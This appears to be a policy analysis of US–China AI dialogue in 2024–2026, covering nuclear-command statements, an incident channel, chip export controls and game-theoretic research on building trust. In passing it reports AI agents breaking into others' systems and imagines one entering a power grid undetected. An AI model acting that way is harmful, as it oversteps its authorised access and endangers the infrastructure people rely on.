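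aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement. MacCarthy and Schonander's explanation, that each leader already wanted this for his own country, accounts for it at least as well. The statement also left a lot out. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but an AI system could still interpret the radar signals or recommend a response to the person deciding. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He wants the two governments to work out detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

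### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for official talks. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, and the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access, which gave Beijing a new example of exclusion.

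At their Beijing summit of 13–15 May, Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18 weeks. On 7 September, the Chinese foreign ministry was still saying only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters and discussed AI alongside tariffs and trade. Bessent proposed the incident-warning system there. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic issues. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites Reuters as reporting that the two sides did not discuss US controls on advanced AI chips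 and chipmaking equipment. 聯合新聞網 calls the session the first AI dialogue between the two countries, so it does not count it as a second round of the Geneva talks.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

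Bessent gave the fullest public description of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports Xie's call for wider cooperation on trade, science and culture, but takes its details about AI from Bessent. Since May, most of what outsiders know about the content of the talks has come from American officials, mainly Bessent, who has an interest in presenting them as a success.

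Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the AI session was scheduled for the 27th. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two teams had settled the date and were working on the agenda and participants, partly online and partly in person. On 24 November Caixin still described the session as due that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of the session by 4 December, so there is no confirmation that it took place.

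Their silence is some evidence of a postponement, because the Chinese foreign ministry published its account of the Geneva talks the next day, and both governments spoke publicly about the New York talks at once. But officials may have met at a lower level without announcing it, or decided that the Shenzhen summit had covered enough for the time being. Other economic talks did go ahead. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first session on farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced it the day after it ended.

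### How do the two governments' accounts differ?

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue, with no subject given |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session by November, and a channel for incidents | An "artificial intelligence dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a channel for incidents |
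| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control |

The September accounts agree on nearly everything except the name. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Chinese officials went on saying "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry also gave the dialogue a wider purpose. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the dialogue was part of building "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, so the two governments have agreed to talk without agreeing on what the talks should lead to.

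The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in substance. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks, and make sure AI always stays under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the presidents agreed, and does not mention military AI. The only joint decision it records is to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". The term "super intelligence" appears once, in a list of subjects on which Trump wanted more cooperation.

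Xi had already said much the same at the White House in September, when he called keeping AI under human control a responsibility of the two leading AI powers, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). So his sentence in Shenzhen is poor evidence of a new agreement on military AI. It doesn't contradict Bessent either, since "human control" is broad enough to include weapons and Xinhua's summaries of summits leave things out. China could later deny having made a military commitment without contradicting anything it has published.

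Bessent's wording varied within a single television interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, this would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would violate the first every time a drone chose a target. The last version would require little change, because commanders already decide whether to start major operations.

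Trump made the understanding sound even looser. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*). Meanwhile, both militaries want to automate more. The Epoch Times reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions more quickly and act faster than its opponents. The narrowest version of what Bessent described would not require either military to change these plans.

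The Lima statement is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding, even though Biden and Xi were on worse terms than Trump and Xi. Both governments published it, so either can quote it to the other. If an American official accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, the official could cite only Bessent's interview.

### When did disputes stop earlier talks?

China's response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 is the best evidence that limiting talks to a narrow civilian subject does not protect them from security disputes. Beijing cancelled three sets of military contacts and suspended cooperation in five civilian areas unrelated to Taiwan: climate change, drug control, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases, and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Indonesia that November, but cooperation on drugs did not resume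 until the two met again in California, 15 months after China had suspended it.

Drug control is the closest of these to AI misuse, since both involve criminals, shared information and technical specialists. But the harm was uneven, because Chinese companies made many of the chemicals for the synthetic opioid fentanyl and most of the people it killed were Americans. Washington therefore wanted cooperation more than Beijing did, and Beijing could apply pressure by suspending it, at little loss to itself.

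Suspending an incident channel would give either country less leverage if both had as much to lose. The incidents known so far involved American AI agents breaking into other people's systems, so China could benefit most from warnings and would hurt itself by suspending the channel. Warnings about terrorists who misuse open Chinese models might matter more to the United States. If one kind of warning became much more common than the other, the country that received fewer useful warnings would find it easier to suspend the channel.

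Cooperation can resume after China suspends it. Drugs and the return of migrants were among the areas of cooperation that China suspended in 2022, and in Shenzhen Xi praised cooperation on both as highly effective. His praise shows that neither subject was too sensitive for the two governments to work on. China had stopped because of a dispute over something else, and it resumed when it wanted better relations.

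Beijing was more selective in 2024. It suspended the arms control talks over arms sales but went ahead with the Lima statement and the maritime talks. The AI dialogue did not meet again that year, though China had not publicly suspended it. Washington also links subjects. In 2023 it postponed Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing over the balloon, which delayed discussion of everything else on his agenda.

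Taiwan could interrupt the AI talks even if it is never on their agenda. Beijing counts the AI dialogue as part of "constructive strategic stability", and Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to keep doing the right thing on Taiwan to avoid a major upset in relations. Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua. If Beijing decided that Washington had betrayed its trust over Taiwan, suspending the AI dialogue would be consistent with how China describes it. Nothing on the scale of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan has happened since the talks resumed, so nobody knows whether they would survive a similar event.

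### The chip restrictions of November 2026

In a more recent test, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It acted after allegations, which Chinese officials reject, that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. China's foreign ministry called the rules a typical case of economic coercion, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The day before Trump arrived, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

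Xi then went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since becoming president. The leaders' meeting, the naval talks in Shanghai and the farm talks in Beijing all took place within eight days of the new rules, so the dispute over chips did not cause a general break. If the AI session did not take place on 27 November, the chip rules are an obvious possible cause, since they concern the same technology. But the farm talks are part of the same economic relationship and went ahead that week, so a deliberate suspension is somewhat less likely than a delay.

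China can also retaliate more strongly by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that high-technology industries need, than by cancelling a meeting about AI safety. It dominates the supply of these metals. CNN cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75 per cent below their level before China restricted them. Because China can shut American factories this way, it has little need to use a warning system as leverage. But it might still cancel talks, which would do it little harm, if it wanted to protest without risking a full trade fight.

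Trump and Xi should next meet at the G20 summit in December. Benjamin Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer in Hong Kong, told CNN that the Nvidia affair and the new controls had made the US–China truce more fragile. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, also want tighter controls on technology exports, so the pressure on Washington to restrict chips will probably continue whatever happens in the safety talks.

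### Can the design of the talks protect them?

Economic officials lead the talks on both sides, which gives the talks some protection from military quarrels. In 2022 China cancelled meetings between the two militaries at once, and it took longer to resume them than the climate talks. Bessent and He also meet often about tariffs, which gives them regular chances to repair a problem over AI. Each can point to gains in other areas that would suffer if relations broke down, such as a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side.

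Having economic officials lead the talks gives less protection from a quarrel over chips, which is itself an economic dispute. The Commerce Department issues the chip controls, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, cannot promise to hold them back. Bessent openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the controls before saying in November that all officials were following Trump's instructions. He Lifeng may therefore be discussing AI risks with a counterpart who cannot explain or delay the measure that most angers Beijing.

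This arrangement also leaves military AI without an obvious forum. Udinmwen says the governments still have to decide which military operations count as major and what a human must do before a weapon fires, but trade officials have no authority to decide either. The Shenzhen understanding will probably remain as vague as the presidents left it until the governments give these decisions to their defence ministries, or to a joint team that includes them.

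MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both officials senior enough to speak for their government and specialists who know how to test a model. In July 2026 they reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, to the first meeting. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought such a senior figure would help only if both sides also brought experts in AI, cyber operations and intelligence. He Lifeng led the Chinese team in September instead. He is senior enough to speak for his government, but he and Bessent are economic officials, so the value of the exchange depends heavily on the specialists they bring.

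American specialists disagree about how much the talks should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want only a regular exchange of technical practice on a short list of risks, with no bargaining. Triolo wants the governments to agree on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and the use of models by non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

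Triolo's list does not fit within a pure safety dialogue, because red lines for cyber operations and military escalation concern what the two states do to each other. McGuire also wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and keep them out of the talks, which he thinks would not rule out cooperation on safety. But tightening the controls while seeking that cooperation would strengthen the Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to contain China. Constraints of that kind would also require far better verification than the two governments have now.

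The modest approach fits what the two governments have agreed, which is a channel for incidents and a plan to compare testing methods. Because the exchange commits nobody to anything, neither government would lose much by cancelling it, but opponents in both capitals also have little to attack. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Officials can resume such a conversation after a quarrel without renegotiating anything.

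### Can chip controls stay off the agenda?

Chinese participants have never fully accepted that safety and chips are separate subjects. In Geneva, their delegation protested about American restrictions, and Chinese experts said at the time that Washington had to give up technological protectionism if it wanted common solutions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that cooperation on AI must be reciprocal, and that China would not accept a subordinate place in risk assessments designed by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. Six months later, Washington restricted a type of cloud service, the chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

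The objection has some merit on safety grounds. A laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between training its next model and testing its current one, and commercial pressure favours training. Chip controls might therefore make Chinese models less safe as well as less capable. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they could still buy under licence, because China wanted to develop its own. If that is right, the shortage is partly Beijing's choice. But Bessent was defending the controls, and Chinese companies may hesitate to depend on a chip whose supply Washington could cut off.

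The case for leaving chips out is that the two governments would otherwise bargain over every safety measure. If Beijing could ask for chips in return for a warning about a terrorist group, trade negotiations might delay the warning for months. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a bargain in which Washington would sell more powerful chips if China restricted its open-source models. They add that Washington, in turn, must not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

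Some Chinese experts accept keeping AI talks separate from the chip dispute. Sun Chenghao said in May that handling the dispute in other meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Chinese negotiators apparently accepted this separation in practice in September, when they discussed AI but not chip controls. But September was an easier test than November because Washington had not announced new restrictions a few days earlier.

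Safety talks are hardest to keep apart from export controls when the export is an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable but, as of July, still limited the latest Mythos to approved American users. Mythos can find unknown software flaws, so restricting it keeps it from criminals who would attack hospitals in both countries, but also from the Chinese engineers who defend Chinese hospitals. If the two governments compare how they test models before release, as Bessent expects, Chinese officials are bound to ask who may use the models that Washington considers too dangerous for general access.

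## Do small steps build trust that carries over to military AI?

Some supporters of the incident channel and the planned comparison of testing methods hope these steps, which do not limit any weapon, will lead to measures that do. They reason that governments that have kept small promises about safety may trust each other enough to make larger ones about their armed forces. Kimmel hopes exchanges of information can lay a foundation for more ambitious arrangements. Xiao expects practical work between experts to restore some trust over time, but only enough to manage risks while the wider political differences remain.

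### Four theories of how cooperation grows

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy that one side could start alone, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). A government announces a concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension, and invites its rival to respond in some way. It then makes the promised concession and continues with others for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once. Each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*. GRIT is based on the assumption that mistrust makes rivals misread each other, and that misreading becomes harder when one of them repeatedly announces concessions and then makes them.

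President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's work. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. The Diplomat's *Strategic reassurance an important agenda* (2014) says the Soviet government printed his speech in full in newspapers with 10 million readers and let citizens hear a recording on Voice of America, which it normally jammed. By August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. *Just GRIT and Bear It*, from the Italian research institute IAI, says President George H. W. Bush later used the same approach. In September 1991 he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight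 days later.

Neither case proves that the concessions created the trust. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments less than eight months before Kennedy spoke, and his speech also announced test-ban talks they had already agreed to hold. By September 1991 the Cold War was almost over.

In Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, a concession builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to make it. Political scientists call such a concession a costly signal, because it hurts a state that wants to exploit its rival more than one that wants to cooperate. Kydd applies the theory to Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without waiting for a treaty. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks. Kennedy's pause in atmospheric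 testing was a weaker signal, since the United States had finished a large series of tests only months earlier and could stop for a while without losing much.

Economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models partners who decide together how much to risk. They generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Partners who mean to cheat reveal themselves quickly, and well-meaning partners can come to cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first. A research summary on Grantome, a grants database, gives arms reductions as an example. Countries rarely agree to large cuts all at once, because a country that made them would be in great danger if the other cheated.

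The scholar David Mitrany proposed a different route in *A Working Peace System* (1943). His theory, functionalism, holds that governments should create joint bodies to meet practical needs such as transport and health. As people came to depend on these bodies, political divisions would matter less. MacCarthy and Schonander have a similar but much more modest hope for AI. They think the bilateral talks could grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries who would meet regularly but not regulate.

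The best evidence for functionalism is Western Europe, where six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in 1951 and agreed on a common market in 1957. But cooperation did not spread as easily to defence. The French parliament rejected a plan for a European army in 1954, and Western Europe kept relying on American protection.

Technical cooperation can succeed while military rivalry gets worse. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor later led the campaign. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Meanwhile, Soviet laboratories were developing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992.

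Kydd and Watson take each side's aims as fixed and ask how the other side can discover them. Osgood wanted to correct mistaken beliefs about those aims, while Mitrany expected cooperation to change what people wanted. An exchange about AI testing that revealed nothing about Chinese or American intentions would therefore do nothing for trust on Kydd's theory, but on Mitrany's it could still be worthwhile, provided both governments came to depend on it.

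### What does one cooperative round reveal?

Suppose Washington sees a 0.3 chance that Beijing would reciprocate cooperation on military AI, and needs a chance of at least 0.67 before it will risk that cooperation. The two governments first cooperate on something smaller. If Beijing is the kind of government that reciprocates, it will certainly cooperate in this first round. If it is an exploiter that would cheat in this round 90 per cent of the time, it will cooperate only 10 per cent of the time. When Washington sees Beijing cooperate, its belief should rise to

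0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81.

That is enough for military cooperation. But if an exploiter would cheat in the first round only 10 per cent of the time, the belief rises to just

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32.

Beijing behaves the same way in both cases. Washington's conclusion depends on how an exploiter would have behaved, which it has to guess. To reach 0.67 after one round, Washington would have to believe that an exploiter would cheat at least 79 per cent of the time. Beijing can make the same calculation about Washington.

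An exploiter has little reason to cheat on a small step, because cheating would lose it the chance of a larger gain later. More small steps may not help. If an exploiter had an independent 10 per cent chance of cheating in every round, 15 cooperative rounds would raise Washington's belief that its rival is not an exploiter from 0.3 to above 0.67. But an exploiter that was waiting for the larger gain would cooperate in all 15 rounds, and the belief would stay at 0.3.

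This problem can arise even when a rival isn't plotting anything. A Chinese or American government that would exploit any limit on weapons might still sincerely want to stop terrorists from making a pathogen. If nine out of ten governments that would exploit such limits would also share warnings about terrorists, receiving those warnings raises the estimated probability of military cooperation only from 0.3 to 0.32. The warnings are good evidence only that the rival can cooperate against terrorists.

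Small steps can also damage trust when they go wrong. Suppose a cooperative government would deliver a promised warning on time 90 per cent of the time, and an exploiter 50 per cent of the time. A timely warning would raise the rival's belief that the government is cooperative from 0.3 to 0.44, but a late or missing one would lower it to 0.08. If the warning was late because a company had not noticed what its AI agent was doing, the rival might mistake the delay for bad faith. Governments that want to build trust should therefore begin with promises they are confident they can keep.

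### Testing the theories in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory with a two-round game. In the second round, exploiters received $1 for cheating a partner who cooperated and $0.67 if both cooperated. For cooperative players, these two amounts were swapped. Both types received $0.33 if both players cheated and nothing if only their partner cheated. First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a number that ranged from 0.2 to 2.

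These payoffs determine how large the first step must be to reveal an exploiter. An exploiter who cheats in the first round gains $0.33 × a, whatever its partner does, where a is the value of the first round relative to the second. But cheating exposes it, so it loses the chance to gain an extra $0.67 by cheating a cooperative partner in the second round. If p is the chance that the partner is cooperative, the exploiter should cheat in the first round only when 0.33a > 0.67p, or a > 2p. With p at 0.3, the first round has to be worth more than 60 per cent as much as the second. It also has to be worth less than about 150 per cent as much, or cooperative players will be too afraid to take part.

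Kydd concludes that cooperative states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. In the formula, the lower p is, the smaller the first step needed to expose an exploiter. But when p is 0.3, the step is still large compared with what follows. Withholding a warning about a terrorist would gain an exploiter far less than 60 per cent of what it could gain by breaking a limit on military AI.

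Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game repeatedly at Purdue University. Players knew their own type but knew only the odds that their partner was cooperative, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. Cooperation in the first round was a better sign that a player was a cooperative type when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated were cooperative types, compared with almost 85 per cent at the highest. As Kydd predicts, pairs of cooperative players did best when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high.

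Yet these pairs did much worse than the theory predicts. Even at the best level of first-round stakes, both players cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 per cent of the time. When the chance of a cooperative partner was one in three, at least one player failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Many players were too pessimistic, so distrust can persist even after a well-designed first step. In situations where cooperative players should have cooperated in the first round, those who cheated guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

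The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of GRIT in the 1970s. In one experiment, people penalised an opponent that followed a fixed programme. The opponent retaliated with an equal penalty, with a penalty of 20 or five points, or not at all, then made and kept a series of promises to cooperate. People who had suffered equal retaliation were at first more cooperative than those who had lost 20 or five points, but the difference faded, probably because the opponent never punished anyone who took advantage of its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did about as well as one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment is weak support for starting with a show of strength. It does suggest that a government using GRIT should be ready to respond if its rival exploits a concession.

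Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied what happens when stakes rise. They had 110 University of Wisconsin students each play 20 two-round games, with a new partner for each game. In each round, players could take a number of points for themselves or give three times as many to their partner. The numbers for the two rounds always added up to ten, but the split varied from game to game.

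| Share of the stakes in the second round | Players who cooperated in the first round | Players who cooperated in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 30% | 16% | 22% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 70% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

Players cooperated most when little was at stake, but early cooperation seldom lasted. In 232 of the games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round, but they both cooperated again in only 26 of these games (11 per cent). Starting small still raised total earnings, which were highest when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Cooperation between states would probably break down more slowly than it did in the experiment, because the players all knew that the second round was the last and that no punishment could follow.

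*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reports a later version in which players divided the stakes themselves. They learned to start small, and this helped them more than when the experimenters imposed the same division. This is mildly encouraging for governments, which have to agree on their first steps without anyone to impose them.

The economist Maoliang Ye and three colleagues found more lasting benefits from gradual steps in a different kind of game. In July 2010 they recruited 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University of China in Beijing and put them in groups of four. Each player received 20 points in every round and could give a set number of them to a common project. If all four gave, each got back twice what they had given. If anyone refused, the others lost the points they had given.

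The set number was usually 14 in the last six of the 12 rounds. Eighteen groups started at 14, another 18 played six rounds at two points and then jumped to 14, and another 18 rose to 14 in steps of two. In the final round, all four players contributed in 11 of the groups that had risen gradually (61 per cent), six of those that had jumped (33 per cent) and three of those that had started at 14 (17 per cent).

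The experimenters then mixed the players into new groups. Those who had moved up gradually carried some of their confidence over to these strangers. They were initially 12 percentage points more likely to give than the others, but soon became less willing when their new partners let them down.

Gradual steps worked better in Beijing because the players were in an assurance game, where they only had to overcome the fear that someone would hold back. The Wisconsin players were in a prisoner's dilemma. A careful series of steps could help a great deal if limiting military AI is like the Beijing game, but otherwise the Wisconsin results are a better guide.

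### What can students show about states?

Nuclear powers have more at stake than the students in these experiments, who earned about $3 each in Beijing and no more than $24 in Wisconsin. But larger sums may not change behaviour much. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examined an American television show in which contestants chose whether to cooperate with a partner over a shared prize. Almost half cooperated, and behaviour hardly changed as the prize rose from $200 to more than $10,000.

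Other differences matter more. Players in these games learned the outcome of each round immediately, while a government may never discover that its rival withheld a warning. The players also knew the payoffs, had no history with their partners and could lose without serious harm. A government that disarmed and then discovered that its rival had cheated might not be able to recover.

Experiments like these are most useful for showing that an idea fails even in favourable conditions. The players at Purdue struggled to build trust even though the experimenters had told them the exact odds and payoffs, so officials should not assume that a good first step will be enough. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might calculate better than students, but they attribute worst-case thinking to personality, culture and institutions, which also affect governments.

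### Climbing from safety to military rules

Xiao's proposals for AI include agreeing on terms, comparing safety tests, exploring ways to communicate about incidents, and holding joint or parallel exercises. These could be the first in a series of steps towards military cooperation that ends with rules for military AI. A step would build less trust if a state that meant to exploit its rival would also take it.

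| Step | Would an exploiter take it? | What would the other side learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms | Yes, at almost no cost | What its rival means by them |
| Compare evaluation methods | Yes, to learn from the rival | How competent its rival's specialists are |
| Notify each other of incidents | Yes for minor ones, less readily for embarrassing ones | Whether its rival admits failures |
| Hold joint exercises | Probably, to study the rival's procedures | Whether its rival can act on a warning |
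| Adopt military rules | Only if they cost little or it could evade them | Much about its rival's intentions, if the rules are costly and it can check them |

Notifying a rival of an AI accident could be the most revealing of the safety steps. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power grid and left no trace, Washington could probably keep quiet without being caught, so a prompt report would show that it was willing to accept embarrassment to prevent harm. But the report would still be evidence about how Washington handles accidents, and Beijing could reasonably doubt that it revealed much about American plans for autonomous weapons.

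The step from joint exercises to military rules is much larger than any before it. Taking it all at once would resemble the jump from two points to 14 in the Beijing experiment, though the game does not measure the size of the real step. It would also give a state that plans to exploit the other a reason to behave well until that step. Governments could add smaller military steps in between, such as extending the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air to uncrewed ships and aircraft. Neither navy would have to reveal its software, because each can see whether the other's drone keeps its distance.

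Safety work could help with military talks even if it built little trust. After several exercises, each government would know which office to call, which words cause confusion and which officials understand the technology. This would make governments better at cooperating but not more willing to do so. What they had learned could also help in a crisis, if a military AI system behaved strangely and neither side wanted the incident to lead to war.

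Another possibility is to adapt GRIT. For example, Washington could promise to tell Beijing for six months about any American AI agent it discovered in a Chinese hospital network, and invite Beijing to make a similar promise. Washington would keep its promise even if Beijing did not reciprocate, but could end the arrangement if Beijing abused the information. The promise would be most informative if it covered incidents that Beijing could not discover on its own, but Beijing would then be unable to check whether Washington was reporting them.

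Governments can also learn about each other from domestic decisions, which depend less on what the rival does. If China required its AI companies to report accidents abroad, or the United States required its armed forces to publish how they test AI-enabled weapons, each would probably have reasons of its own. A government afraid of being exploited may find such a decision easier than a diplomatic concession. However, if it would have made the same decision whatever its intentions towards its rival, the rival can learn little about those intentions from it.

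### Do confidence-building measures follow better relations?

Critics think advocates of confidence-building measures often mistake an effect of better relations for a cause. Marie-France Desjardins warned against overselling such measures in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996). When relations are bad, governments reject measures that would reveal much and accept only weak ones. They accept stronger measures after their leaders have decided to improve relations, and the measures then get credit for the improvement.

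European history partly supports the critics. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries agreed in Helsinki to give at least 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The agreement did not prevent renewed hostility after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1981 Moscow announced a huge exercise near Poland but did not say how many troops would take part. A much stronger agreement followed in Stockholm in 1986, requiring 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 troops or more and allowing inspections that governments could not refuse. By then, Gorbachev had come to power and wanted better relations with the West.

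India and Pakistan have had even less success building trust this way. Their yearly exchange of nuclear site lists may have made attacks on those sites less likely, but it has not kept them from fighting or led to limits on either country's nuclear weapons.

Supporters can answer that the early measures still helped. Negotiators in Stockholm could build on more than ten years of experience with the Helsinki rules, so they had less to design once Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. A measure can also prevent a collision or false alarm that would have worsened relations, without anyone noticing. These are good reasons to have confidence-building measures, but they don't show that the measures make hostile governments trust each other.

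The revival of the US–China AI talks fits the critics' account better. Trump and Xi decided to improve relations months before their officials agreed on an incident channel. The channel therefore cannot have caused that decision, though it may help the better relations last.

### Would safety talks leave out the gravest risk?

Some people object that starting with misuse and accidents postpones the most dangerous subject. A terrorist might use AI to kill many people, but the United States and China could kill far more if a military AI system misread a threat and started a nuclear war. Both countries are building AI into their armed forces now. If safety talks took five years to reach military rules, commanders might by then depend on systems the rules were meant to restrain. Leaders could also point to a successful exchange on terrorism as proof that they had AI risks under control.

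This objection is strong against a plan that bars all discussion of military AI until the safety talks have built enough trust, but weaker against one that only keeps military AI out of one set of meetings. Defence officials can still discuss drones or nuclear command elsewhere, and cancelling an exchange on terrorism would not make them more likely to agree.

It's also uncertain which risk is gravest. An engineered pandemic could kill as many people as a nuclear war, and some researchers fear that AI systems acting outside human control could do even more harm. Suppose military AI accounted for five times as much expected harm as terrorist misuse, and successful talks on either would prevent the same share of the harm. If talks about military AI were only a tenth as likely to succeed as talks about misuse, an hour spent on misuse would prevent twice as much harm as an hour spent on military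 AI. If they were half as likely to succeed, the hour on military AI would prevent two and a half times as much. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and the comparison matters only if the talks compete for the same officials, which Bessent's trade team and the two militaries largely don't.

### The actual order of US–China agreements

The two governments discussed weapons before they had agreed on terms or incident reports, which suggests that trust did not have to grow from safety subjects to military ones. Their first joint position on an AI risk was the nuclear statement of November 2024. They did not agree on an incident channel until 22 months later, still use different names for their dialogue, and have announced no joint exercises. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions came only eight weeks after the channel, before either government had reported using it.

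This sequence shows that states can reach some agreements on military AI without a successful safety programme. It also fits the former American officials' view that nuclear risk is one of the more feasible subjects. But the nuclear statement required little of either president. An untrustworthy government could have made it too, so it may have revealed no more about intentions than an easy promise about terrorism would have.

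A defender of small steps could therefore argue that the nuclear statement was a small step, because it demanded little even though its subject was grave. On that view, negotiators should order their steps by how much each government stands to lose, regardless of whether the subject is civilian or military. A shared rule that humans must authorise nuclear strikes could come early, while an exchange of secret test methods for biological weapons would come much later.

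It is harder to argue that the incident channel led to the Shenzhen understanding. Eight weeks without a publicly known warning gave the two governments almost no evidence of how the other would behave. A simpler explanation is that the presidents wanted results from both meetings and chose promises that required little of them.

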